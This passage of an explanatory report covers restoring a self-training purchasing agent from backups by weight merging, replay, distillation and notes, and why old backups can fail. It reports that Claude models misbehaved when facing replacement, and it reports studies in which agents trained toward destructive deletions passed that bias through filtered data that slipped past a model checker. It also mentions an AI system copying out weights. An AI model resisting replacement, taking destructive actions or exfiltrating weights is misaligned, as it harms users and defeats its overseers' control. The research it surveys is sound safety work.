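Horoi and colleagues trace this to memorisation. Early in training, a model learns what its examples have in common. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounts for more than half of the remaining error, and the model increasingly fits these one by one. This changes the weights in ways that differ from model to model and conflict when the models are merged. More than half of the examples that a model got right before the merge and wrong afterwards were among the hardest 30%. Leaving the hardest examples out of training did not help, and merges worked best when the models had trained on all the examples.

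If this carries over to the purchasing agent, a merge is most likely to lose the unusual cases, such as how a supplier behaved during a strike, and these are also the hardest to relearn. Common patterns are more likely to survive, but the agent could relearn those from a few weeks of ordinary invoices.

With Qwen models, Kozodoi and colleagues found that TIES worked best when each model had been trained past the point where it performed best alone. In their view, models trained this long make more errors that other models don't share, and TIES filters out many of these while simple averaging passes them on. They suggest that their results differ from those of Horoi and colleagues because they used larger language models and a less restricted form of low-rank adaptation. Horoi and colleagues also found that loosening this restriction reduces the damage from longer training. For low-rank adaptation,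 both studies support the claim that longer separate training hurts simple averaging, but its effect on TIES is unsettled.

The choice of method matters even more for narrow behaviours. Kozodoi and colleagues included a model trained to refuse harmful requests in each merge. With the largest Qwen model, the model merged by simple averaging refused 25.5% of harmful requests when every model had trained for its best length, and 6.0% when they had trained five times as long. With TIES, the rates were 53.5% and 64.0%. "Check this supplier's invoices" is a similarly narrow behaviour, and an average score across all purchasing tasks could hide its loss, so the company should test for it separately after any merge.

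These results don't translate directly into days. In both studies, the extra training repeated the same examples many times, which encourages memorisation. The purchasing agent sees new invoices every evening, so 60 evenings may not have the same effect, though its weights may still drift steadily away from the backup. Kozodoi and colleagues tested points on a straight line between pairs of models and found that the error in the middle rose with training time, but only moderately, even at five times the best length. They think low-rank adaptation keeps models close enough that they can still be merged.

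### Models with overlapping aims

The purchasing agent's lessons overlap, unlike the separate tasks in most of these experiments. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) studied a situation closer to the agent's in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, whose aims could overlap or conflict. They merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks.

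Of the six merging methods, only plain task arithmetic, which adds the changes together, reliably improved on the base model, and its average gain across all the benchmarks was generally under 1%. More elaborate methods, which sort the changes to reduce interference, mostly scored close to the base model. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to extract the useful part of a mixed set of changes.

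Task arithmetic improved here as more models were merged, but in the image experiments it got worse with more tasks. These findings are compatible because Ramesh and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's skill survived, while Hitit and colleagues measured whether the merged model beat the base model on general questions. A merged purchasing agent could become slightly better at general reasoning and still forget which supplier ships late in December.

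### Carrying an update between versions of one model

A smaller group of studies transfers updates between versions of a model, which is closer to the company's problem. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) takes the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a base model and adds them to a newer version, without further training. The resulting model often performs about as well as one made by fine-tuning the newer version directly. The paper also describes transferring updates back to an older model that suits a user better, as the company would be doing.

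*PortLLM* (2024) makes a similar case for low-rank additions, treating them as patches that a user can move to an updated base model. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested such reuse and found that, with the old addition, every updated model did worse than the original model. The paper argues that the addition fitted the base model less well the more that model had changed.

These results conflict less than they appear to because the studies used different baselines. The transfer study compared the patched new model with a new model fine-tuned from scratch, while *ReLoRA* compared the patched new model with the old model the patch was made for. A patch can work less well on the new model than on the old one and still be about as good as fresh training.

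The second comparison is the stricter one for the purchasing agent. The company still has the saved day-90 copy, for which the 60 evenings of updates were made, so it can measure what is lost by moving them to the earlier version. It can compare how the merged agent and the day-90 copy handle the same recent orders and invoices, excluding those from the trusted supplier. For that supplier's invoices, it should compare the merged agent with the day-30 version, which still checked them.

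## Can the earlier version relearn what it lost?

Instead of merging weights, the company can retrain the day-30 version by replay or by distillation from the saved day-90 version. It could also leave the weights unchanged and give the day-30 version notes to read. In each case the material comes from an agent with a bad habit, so relearning can bring the habit back.

### Replay of recorded experience

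For replay, the company needs records of what the agent saw, what it did and how things turned out. For an invoice, these are the invoice itself, the order, the delivery note, the agent's decision and any later correction. The company can then either repeat the 60 evenings of training in their original order, or give the recorded invoices to the day-30 version, let it make new decisions and train it on how good they were.

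*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes two ways to replay saved attempts at tasks. Both start from the model as it was before training and make the saved responses more probable, without using rewards. Trajectory replay uses the batches in chronological order, one training step each, to reproduce the model's performance throughout training. Endpoint replay aims to reproduce only the final performance, and in the paper's example it cycles over the last two batches. Endpoint replay would suit a company that kept few records, but the purchasing agent's last records are the worst ones to copy, because by then it had been approving the supplier's invoices unchecked for weeks.

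Replay does not reproduce the original agent exactly. *NFQ2.0* (2025) repeated a recorded run of 134 episodes in which a controller learned to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The repeat used the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Its controller after 133 episodes did well, the one after 134 was less reliable, and none matched the original at both swinging up and balancing. The company has an advantage because its replay starts from the agent's own day-30 weights, but it should still test several checkpoints from the replay instead of taking the last.

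Raw records take up little storage. If the agent handles 200 documents a day of 100 kilobytes each, 60 days of records take up 1.2 gigabytes, a thousandth of what the 60 nightly backups in the earlier example need. The company should keep the records outside the agent, where a restore can't remove them and the agent can't edit them. It should keep the original documents as well as the agent's summaries. The archive will contain names and bank details, though, and the company may have to delete some of these after a time.

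Repeating all the training takes about as much computing as it did the first time, but the company does not have to wait 60 days for new invoices. Replay cannot recover anything missing from the records, such as a phone call in which a supplier explained a delay. The records also show only what followed from the agent's own choices. If the agent never tried a cheaper supplier, the day-30 version cannot learn from replay how that supplier would have performed.

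### Resets that keep the records

Experiments in reinforcement learning show that an agent can go back and relearn from its own records. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that train repeatedly on a replay buffer of their past interactions. Such an agent can fit its earliest experience so closely that it learns little from what comes later. In one test, an agent that trained nine times per step performed poorly at making a simulated four-legged robot run. The researchers gave its buffer to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected good data but could no longer learn from it.

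Nikishin and colleagues then replaced some or all of the network's layers with random ones at fixed intervals, while keeping the buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, one standard algorithm's average score over the middle half of the results rose from 501 to 656. In a task where resets brought no benefit, the agent regained its old level within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, so the quick recovery depended on the stored records.

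The company would start from a trained backup instead of random weights, which should make relearning easier, but its records are less trustworthy than the simulator's, which included the true reward after every step. In the company's records, an approval that paid for the same goods twice looks like a success until someone notices the second charge. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes periodic resets to stop an agent from overfitting to early data corrupted by noise. Random errors partly cancel out, but the purchasing agent's unchecked approvals all err in the same direction, so resetting the agent and training it on them would teach it the same habit again.

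A reset also makes the agent worse until it has relearned, which is a serious problem for an agent that spends money. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) avoids this by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the first one's records. At fixed intervals the acting network is reset and the other takes over, so a reset network relearns before it acts again. Across four simulated control tasks, each at two training intensities, AltNet had the best overall learning curve in seven of the eight cases and beat ordinary resets by about 12% on average. When the agents trained only once per step, performance collapsed with ordinary resets but not with AltNet.

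### When good records teach the fault

The invoices that led the purchasing agent to trust the supplier also taught it the supplier's billing schedule and discounts. These invoices are genuine, so a search for false records would not find them. Deleting them would remove the useful lessons along with the harmful trust.

Suppose the supplier sent 150 invoices in the lost period and charged twice on two of them. The company can filter the records in several ways:

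- It can delete everything about this supplier. This requires knowing only which supplier is involved, but it loses the discounts and billing dates.
- It can delete only the unchecked approvals. For this it must know which approvals the agent gave without a check, and the records may not show that. The remaining records would contain no example of the agent checking this supplier's invoices.
- It can correct the records, by running the skipped check on all 150 invoices and entering the result. This keeps the useful lessons and adds two examples in which the check found an error.

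Correcting the records is the best choice if the company still has the orders and delivery notes. But 148 of the 150 corrected records still show a supplier whose invoices match. If the training rewards the agent for clearing invoices quickly, and counts a missed double charge as no worse than a few lost minutes, the agent may learn to skip the check again. In that case the company also has to change the reward, as Cursor did when its model learned to send broken commands.

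All this assumes the company knows what the fault is. If it knows the behaviour but not the cause, it can first find the date the behaviour began. It tests the middle backup from the period with a duplicate invoice, then the middle backup of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About six rounds are enough for 60 backups, as long as the habit stayed once it had appeared. The company can then train copies of the last clean backup on different parts of the next day's records and see which part produces the habit. If the company has not noticed a fault, it cannot test for it, and a filter will remove it only by luck.

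### Distillation from the current version

Distillation needs no records of the lost period, but the company must have kept the day-90 version in working order, including the memories and tools it relied on. The company collects typical tasks and has the day-90 version, the teacher, answer them. It then trains the day-30 version, the student, on those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead, and at every point the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each possible next token.

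Most recent evidence comes from the opposite direction, in which an earlier version teaches a later one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that got better at knowledge, code and reasoning in a later round of training but lost useful conventions. Its parent, the version before that round, then taught it by minimising

*L* = ½ · KL(*p*<sub>T</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>S</sub>) + ½ · KL(*p*<sub>S</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>T</sub>)

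averaged over all positions in the answer. Here *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term raises the probability of wording that the teacher still uses, and the second lowers the probability of wording that the teacher rejects. Distillation recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks, while most of the later gains remained.

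*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports a similar recovery. A model's score for extracting answers from texts in Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7 after further training. Distilling from the earlier checkpoint for 20 steps raised it to 47.1, recovering about 90% of the loss, but the model's answers remained longer than the earlier checkpoint's. The two papers use similar names for their checkpoints and may describe the same models, so they should not count as independent evidence.

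If the company uses the same method with the day-90 version as the teacher, the second term would suppress the behaviour that the company restored, because the teacher gives a low probability to "compare this with the delivery note" on the trusted supplier's invoices. The company should leave these invoices out of the training.

*Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general way to decide when to trust a teacher. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning and kept all the checkpoints. In one run, the final checkpoint of a search agent solved 2,808 validation tasks, but 4,553 tasks had each been solved by at least three of the run's 100 checkpoints. To recover the missing abilities, they used the best checkpoint as the student and the others as possible teachers. Both student and teacher attempt each training problem several times, and the student learns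 only from its own failed attempts at problems where the teacher succeeds more often. This raised average accuracy on seven search benchmarks by 2.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. The method discards most of the attempts it generates, which adds to the computation required.

The company could use this rule with the day-90 version as the teacher, so that it teaches only what it does better than the day-30 version. The result depends on how the company scores success. If an invoice counts as a success once it is approved on time, the careless day-90 version scores higher. If the company checks each decision against the order and the delivery note, the day-30 version scores higher on the two duplicates, so the rule excludes them, and the two versions score the same on the other 148 invoices.

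Distillation cannot pass on knowledge that the teacher has forgotten or that the chosen tasks do not draw on. For example, a list of typical purchasing tasks probably contains nothing about how a supplier behaves during a strike.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Leaving out the supplier's invoices may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train the student on the rest. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal more often, although it was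 never given the instruction about cats.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains that when the two share base parameters, a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families.

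Models can share an origin to different degrees. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal and shared varying amounts of history with the students. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the animal more strongly than any of the control students, whose teachers lacked the preference.

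| Teacher and student (small Pythia models) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also tested how well traits transfer between checkpoints of one model. Transfer was strong between checkpoints from late in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, and weak between earlier ones. With on-policy distillation, traits passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same model, so a company using this method could not prevent the transfer by choosing a student from another model family.

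The experiment most relevant to the company is in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026). The researchers trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when gentler options were available. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports, and the researchers removed every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool. On 100 ambiguous tasks, student agents trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

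Some of this came from the format of the plans. Students of a teacher trained in the same format to take reversible actions scored 6.9%. The difference remained when the agents could investigate before acting. The biased students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the untrained model. A second language model that checked the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and the bias did not fall. Results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the main test, so one clean result after a restore would be weak evidence that the bias was gone.

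The day-90 version of the purchasing agent grew out of the day-30 version, so the two share far more than a base model. The day-30 version would therefore probably pick up traits from the day-90 version's outputs, even those about pallets and delivery dates. This is an inference, since none of these studies restored an agent and retrained it on its successor's outputs. Replay carries the same risk when the records include text the agent wrote.

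The invoice habit may not pass on in this way, partly because it applies to a single supplier. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the behaviour, though the researchers caution that this teacher had learned its habit less thoroughly. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the prompt and on the size of the low-rank addition, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it under full training, but in a very small model. A broader trait, such as a tendency to trust suppliers and skip checks, seems more likely to pass on than the rule about one supplier.

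A trait may also persist when the company restores and reteaches the model several times. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a fresh copy of the same base model on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, then used that copy to teach the next one, continuing for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. Without the model's standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although a measurement of their internal states still showed the preference. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because most of their outputs passed the filter, so these figures don't show how often a trait would last this long.

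A few defences exist, but none has been tested on restored agents. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the trait passes mostly through a few tokens, at points where teachers with different traits would have written different things, and that leaving these tokens out of training mostly stops it. The company could find such points by comparing the day-30 and day-90 versions, but everything useful the agent learned also shows up as a difference, so leaving out these tokens could remove good lessons too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* looks for a change in the weights that recurs when a student trains on different sets of the teacher's data, which can reveal a trait nobody knew to look for. The simplest protection is to train on material the agent did not write, such as suppliers' documents, delivery records and the accountant's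 decisions.

### Knowledge in notes

The earlier version can also read what it needs to know. The company starts the saved day-90 version without access to email or payments, and the staff question it about open orders, changes at suppliers and anything unusual. They check the answers against the original documents and put them into the restored agent's memory, without changing its weights. Transformer compares a frozen model that works from stored notes to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

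This route needs the least preparation because it works with the day-90 version or the raw records. A person can also read and correct everything that passes between the two versions. It mainly takes staff time, and the agent has to search and read the notes for every task. The raw records are too long to read each time. According to Transformer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, can read at most about 2 million tokens at once, or 25 novels. If the agent handles 200 documents a day of 500 words each, that limit covers roughly two weeks of records.

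Notes work best for facts, such as prices and contacts. A skill the agent acquired over many evenings of training is hard to write down, and the day-90 version may not be able to explain it. That version may also leave the fault out of its notes, because it considers passing the supplier's invoices normal. The staff therefore need to ask it how it handles each supplier, as well as what has changed.

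The experiments on subliminal learning concern training, so they give no reason to think that an agent picks up hidden traits by reading. But it could pick them up if the evening training later includes the day-90 version's notes. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that students took on a preference from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference for one animal rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The company should either have a person rewrite the notes from the sources before training on them or leave them out.

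### A delayed copy

Relearning takes time, but the company can do much of it in advance by keeping a second copy of the agent that never acts and learns from the main agent's records after a delay of, say, 28 days. During the delay, staff or a separate program check the main agent's decisions against orders, delivery notes and bank statements, and correct or remove the records of bad ones. If the main agent turns out to have a fault, the company stops it and lets the copy take over.

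Databases have long offered a simpler version of this. PostgreSQL and MySQL, two widely used database programs, let an administrator keep a replica that applies every change after a fixed delay. If someone notices a mistaken table deletion within the delay, the administrator can stop the replica before it deletes the table too. After that, the table is lost from both, because the replica applies changes without checking them. For the learning agent, checking the records can protect the copy even when detection takes longer than 28 days.

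On day 90, the purchasing agent's copy has learned from the records up to day 62. If the check caught the unchecked approvals as they came up, the copy does not have the habit, and switching to it loses 28 days, compared with 60 for restoring the day-30 backup. If the accountant had found the double charge on day 300, switching to the copy would still lose 28 days, while restoring the backup would lose 270. If the check missed the approvals, the copy began to learn the habit on day 58, and the company has to go back to an old backup.

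A nightly backup is sometimes a better choice than the copy. If the company discovers a fault after ten days, restoring one of last week's backups loses at most ten days, while the copy is 28 days behind. The company should therefore keep nightly backups as well. After either kind of restore, it can replay the missing records once they pass the check. For the copy, that is at most 28 days of records.

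The copy doubles the cost of the evening training, and the checks take staff time, though software can match invoices to orders. Each check catches only certain kinds of fault, so someone who verifies payments every month won't notice that the agent has become rude to suppliers. The copy also shares its origin with the main agent, so it should learn from documents and verified outcomes, and as little as possible from the main agent's text.

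AltNet is the nearest precedent for an agent that learns from another's actions and then takes over, and its second network took over without a drop in performance. That network learned without a delay and from unchecked records, and it acted regularly, so each network's mistakes were soon exposed. A purchasing copy might wait a year before its first real order. To find its mistakes sooner, the company should occasionally have it decide on recent invoices, without sending anything, and compare its decisions with what the checks found.

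## Can a backup become unusable or unsafe to run?

Merging and relearning both depend on the day-30 version still working when the company starts it on day 90. It may fail to run because something it depends on is gone, or it may run but misbehave because its surroundings have changed. The company will immediately notice a backup that won't start, but misbehavior can go unnoticed for weeks.

### Backups that no longer run

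DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts AI agents, lets customers restore a previous version of an agent. According to its *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents*, this works only if everything the old version used is still available, including its knowledge bases (the document collections it searches), its links to functions and other agents, and its guardrails (filters on what the agent may take in or produce). A customer who has deleted a knowledge base cannot restore a version that used it. The saved version apparently stores only a reference to the documents, not a copy.

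The purchasing company's midnight backup includes the agent's own documents, but not the services that other people run. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly such services stop working. Every week for three months, the researchers tested remote servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The sample came from a single hosting platform, and a large supplier's ordering system probably lasts longer than most of these servers.

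A saved copy of a tool's program may no longer work. Liu and colleagues had hoped to test agents on old releases of tool servers, but these often failed because web addresses or other software they relied on had changed. The saved conversation can also be unusable. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that restores agents to the moment after an error, has a separate category for cases in which the software that runs the model rejects the restored history before the model can act.

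Some systems limit how old a backup can be. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts, passwords and permissions, runs on several servers that copy changes to one another. When someone deletes an account, the servers keep a tombstone, like those described earlier for shared memory, but only for a fixed time. Microsoft requires that a backup be no older than this tombstone lifetime, which is 180 days by default. According to Microsoft's *Useful shelf life of a system-state backup of Active Directory*, the default was originally 60 days, which proved too short for servers that were in transit or offline for longer.

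Petri's *Changing the Tombstone Lifetime Attribute in Active Directory*, an article on a trade site, explains that the rule exists because a server that never receives a tombstone never records the deletion. Suppose an administrator makes a backup on day 1 and deletes a former employee's account on day 10. By day 190 the tombstone is gone. A server restored from that backup on day 200 would still have the account, and no other server would have a tombstone to send it.

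The expired backup is intact and the server would start from it, but Microsoft forbids restoring it because the running server would then cause a fault that could go unnoticed. If every server in a single-domain network is destroyed, Microsoft allows the administrator to restore one from a backup of any age and copy the others from it, because no surviving server holds conflicting data. If at least one good server survives, the administrator can set up a new one and let it copy the current data.

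For the two purchasing agents that share a memory, the equivalent limit would be how long the shared memory keeps its tombstones. Restoring a backup older than that could bring back a harmful rule that everyone else had deleted. This is an inference from how directory servers work, and nobody appears to have set such a limit for agents.

### Older code in changed surroundings

In August 2012 the American stock broker Knight Capital returned to older code during an emergency and made its losses worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

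- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter told it when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
- In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
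- On 1 August the first orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders.
- While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven correct servers. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC does not say how much of the trading and loss came after Knight went back to the older code.

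That code had run harmlessly on the same servers a week earlier, presumably because no order carried the flag. By 1 August the senders of orders had given the flag a new meaning, but the old code still acted on the old meaning. A test of the old code alone, using the previous week's orders, would have found nothing wrong. Knight also acted before it knew the cause, although its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. The purchasing company would take a similar risk if it restored an earlier version without knowing what had changed around it.

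Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning.

Restoring an earlier version can also fail to help when the problem lies outside the system. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which sense and act through a physical or simulated body. After an upgrade went live, the researchers introduced sensor noise, slower movement or unfamiliar conditions. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, but task performance recovered only partly, as one would expect if the previous version had to work with the same noisy sensors.

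### Four changes that could affect a restored agent

**Changed tool interfaces.** Researchers have measured how tool changes affect AI agents, though not after a restore. Liu and colleagues compared the first and latest releases of 515 tool servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had been changed or withdrawn. They then had a language model alter a set of tools to imitate real updates. GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower on the altered tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.4% lower. Both agents read the current tool descriptions before they began. A restored purchasing agent could do worse because it would also have notes and scripts written for the old tools.

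Many of the resulting errors are easy to catch. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with renamed fields, extra tools and examples that still used old field names. A program that compares each call with the tool's definition could detect most of the errors, and a repair step corrected failures without retraining.

A call that stays valid but changes meaning is harder to catch. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, give the example of an agent that asks the tool server of GitHub, a code-hosting service, to create a project and supplies only a name. Version 1.4 of the server makes the project private, while version 1.3 makes it public. When the researchers moved their test servers back from 1.4 to 1.3 while such requests were waiting for approval, every one became a request for a public project. In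 this test the tool went back and the request stayed the same. With the purchasing agent, the agent would go back and the tool would stay the same, but the mismatch would be similar. If a supplier's form treated an empty delivery field as "standard" on day 30 and treats it as "express" on day 90, the restored agent will leave the field empty and order express deliveries without any error. Kim and Kang found that requests that explicitly stated "private" stayed private on both versions, so the agent should fill in every field that matters.

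**Memory in a newer format.** Older code failing to read newer data is a well-documented problem in ordinary software, but extending it to agents is an inference. Suppose the agent began storing prices and payment terms in separate fields on day 60, and the company then restores the day-30 code but keeps the current notes. The old search script looks for a single block of text, finds none, and returns the supplier as unknown. The language model could read either layout, but it receives only what the script finds. Searches that rely on numerical summaries of each note can fail in a similar way, because summaries made by two different models are not comparable. The company would have to recompute them for the restored version.

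**Defences learned since the backup.** Kim and Kang found that an older release of one database tool changed data even in read-only mode, while a later release refused the same request in all five trials, so restoring the older release removes that protection. Defences an agent has learned are probably lost in the same way. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the chess agent described earlier repeated a bad move once researchers deleted its note about it. If the purchasing agent learned on day 75 to distrust emails announcing new bank details, the day-30 version will not distrust them. A fraudster can then deliberately try the same trick again, whereas the chess agent faces a particular opening move only by chance.

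**Partners that have adapted to the current version.** Microsoft documents this problem for its directory servers, and applying it to agents is again an inference. Each server numbers its own changes, and its partners store the highest number they have received from it. In the example in *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095*, an administrator copies a server's disk at change 10. The server reaches change 50 and then fails, and the administrator restores the copy.

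The restored server numbers its next change 11. Its partners have already recorded changes up to 50, so they skip every new change up to 50. They also don't send back the old changes 11 to 50, because they have recorded that the server already has them. Users whose accounts were created during those changes are sometimes refused access. The monitoring tools report no errors, and copying works again from change 51, but neither side recovers the changes it missed. Microsoft's restore method avoids this by giving the restored database a new identity, so the partners start a new count.

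The purchasing agent could have the same problem with order numbers. If it had reached order 180 on day 30 and order 400 on day 90, a version restored from day 30 would number its next order 181. The supplier's system may discard it as a duplicate of the order 181 it has already filled, and the goods would never arrive. This is the reverse of the double payments discussed earlier, in which a new reference number let a repeated payment through. The company can prevent it by adding a new prefix to order numbers after each restore.

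### Deciding at the moment of restoring

None of these changes alters the backup itself, so the company cannot certify a backup once and rely on that later. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, make this point formally. They separate the newest saved state from the newest state that present evidence and rules support:

ℓ = the newest *b* in *B* for which Supported(*b*) holds now

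*B* is the set of saved states. For the purchasing company on day 90, the newest saved state is last night's backup, and ℓ is the backup from day 30. If suppliers have since cancelled the access keys in the day 30 backup, or an approval in it has expired, ℓ may be an older backup or may not exist. Even a supported state may allow no safe next action, for instance if nobody knows whether a payment went through. Zhang and Liu therefore count a decision not to resume as correct where the rules require it.

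In the researchers' tests on files, some runs restored a state exactly and finished the task, even though the rules had excluded that state as a starting point. A company that judges a restore only by whether the agent completes its work would miss such cases. The researchers supplied the rules and checks, so the tests do not show how to discover a changed tool or flag that nobody has thought to check.

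### What keeping old weights secures

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model and every model in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and tests in which Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Keeping the weights lets Anthropic make an old model available again.

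Customers may lose access to the model that a backed-up agent runs on. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. On 30 September 2026 it gave notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, according to its *Model deprecations*. If a company restores an agent in December that was built on that model, it will have the agent's notes, instructions and code, but will have to run them on a different model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models.

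Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also covers a report on each retired model and interviews with it, but does not mention the software needed to run the weights. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a reader proposes starting old models from time to time and notes that this would cost more if their dependencies are not trivial to install. Doing so would also show whether the stored weights still run.

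Keeping weights also carries a risk. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines that a model turns out, months after release, to be extremely capable at something like building biological weapons. Someone could steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out, so he argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve weights. A reader replied that the company could store such weights offline for a limited time so that researchers could study them. That would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, and a promise with no exceptions seems hard to defend for such a model. The purchasing agent's backups are far less dangerous, but they contain access keys and bank details, which is a reason not to keep all of them forever.

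### Letting the earlier version read later data

The usual remedy is to make sure that each version of a program can read what the next version writes. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how Amazon does this by making a change in two stages. To switch file formats, Amazon first installs a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. Usually after a few days, it installs a version that writes the new format. If that version fails, Amazon can go back to the previous one, which can read the new files, but no further.

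Waiting a few days between teaching the agent to read a new format and letting it write in that format is enough only if someone notices the fault within a few days. The purchasing company restored a backup from 60 days earlier. It should wait at least as long as the longest detection delay it wants to allow for. If the agent learned to read the new layout on day 20 and began to use it on day 80, the day-30 backup can read every note from the lost period. If the agent learned to read it on day 50 and began to use it on day 60, the day-30 backup cannot read the notes written from day 60 on.

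Amazon also designs programs to keep any field they do not recognise when they save a record again. This matters for an agent that revises its own notes, because if the current version has added a "bank details confirmed" field and the earlier version rewrites the note without it, the next restore or merge will not recover the lost confirmation. The purchasing company cannot arrange any of this for tools that other companies control. It can only have the restored agent fetch the current tool descriptions and check its scripts against them before it sends anything.

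Amazon tests whether a change is reversible instead of relying on reading the code. It installs the change on half of a group of test servers, then on all of them, then removes it, with realistic traffic throughout. The company running the purchasing agent could do a similar test every month by starting an old backup on a separate machine and giving it the current week's invoices, notes and tool descriptions. *SecondChance* checks recorded tool outputs and database values before it lets a restored model act, and the company could use similar checks. The test copy needs simulated suppliers and a simulated bank so that it doesn't place real orders.

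## Does the rising price of restoring make backups less useful?

The longer the lost period, the more a restore costs the purchasing company, because the agent has more to relearn and the company has more promises to settle. The cost rises faster when the agent learns and makes commitments more quickly. A simple formula with invented dollar amounts and rates shows the effect of each.

### A formula for the price

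For a lost period of *a* days, the price of restoring is

*R*(*a*) = *g* · *a*² / (2*r*) + *k* · *m* · *T* · (1 − e<sup>−*a*/*T*</sup>)

- *g* is the value that each day of learning adds to every later day's work, here $2.
- *r* is the speed of relearning. At *r* = 4, the restored agent regains four lost days of learning per working day, on top of its ordinary new lessons.
- *m* is the number of commitments the agent makes per day, here 5.
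- *T* is the average time a commitment stays open, here 20 days.
- *k* is the cost of settling one commitment, here $30.

After a lost period of 60 days, the restored agent's work is worth 60 × $2 = $120 a day less than the work of the version it replaced. It catches up in 60 / 4 = 15 days, as the shortfall shrinks evenly to zero. The shortfall averages $60 a day, so relearning costs 15 × $60 = $900. In general, the shortfall starts at *g* · *a*, averages half of that and lasts *a* / *r* days, so relearning costs *g* · *a*² / (2*r*). Doubling the lost period doubles both the initial shortfall and the time needed to catch up, so relearning costs four times as much.

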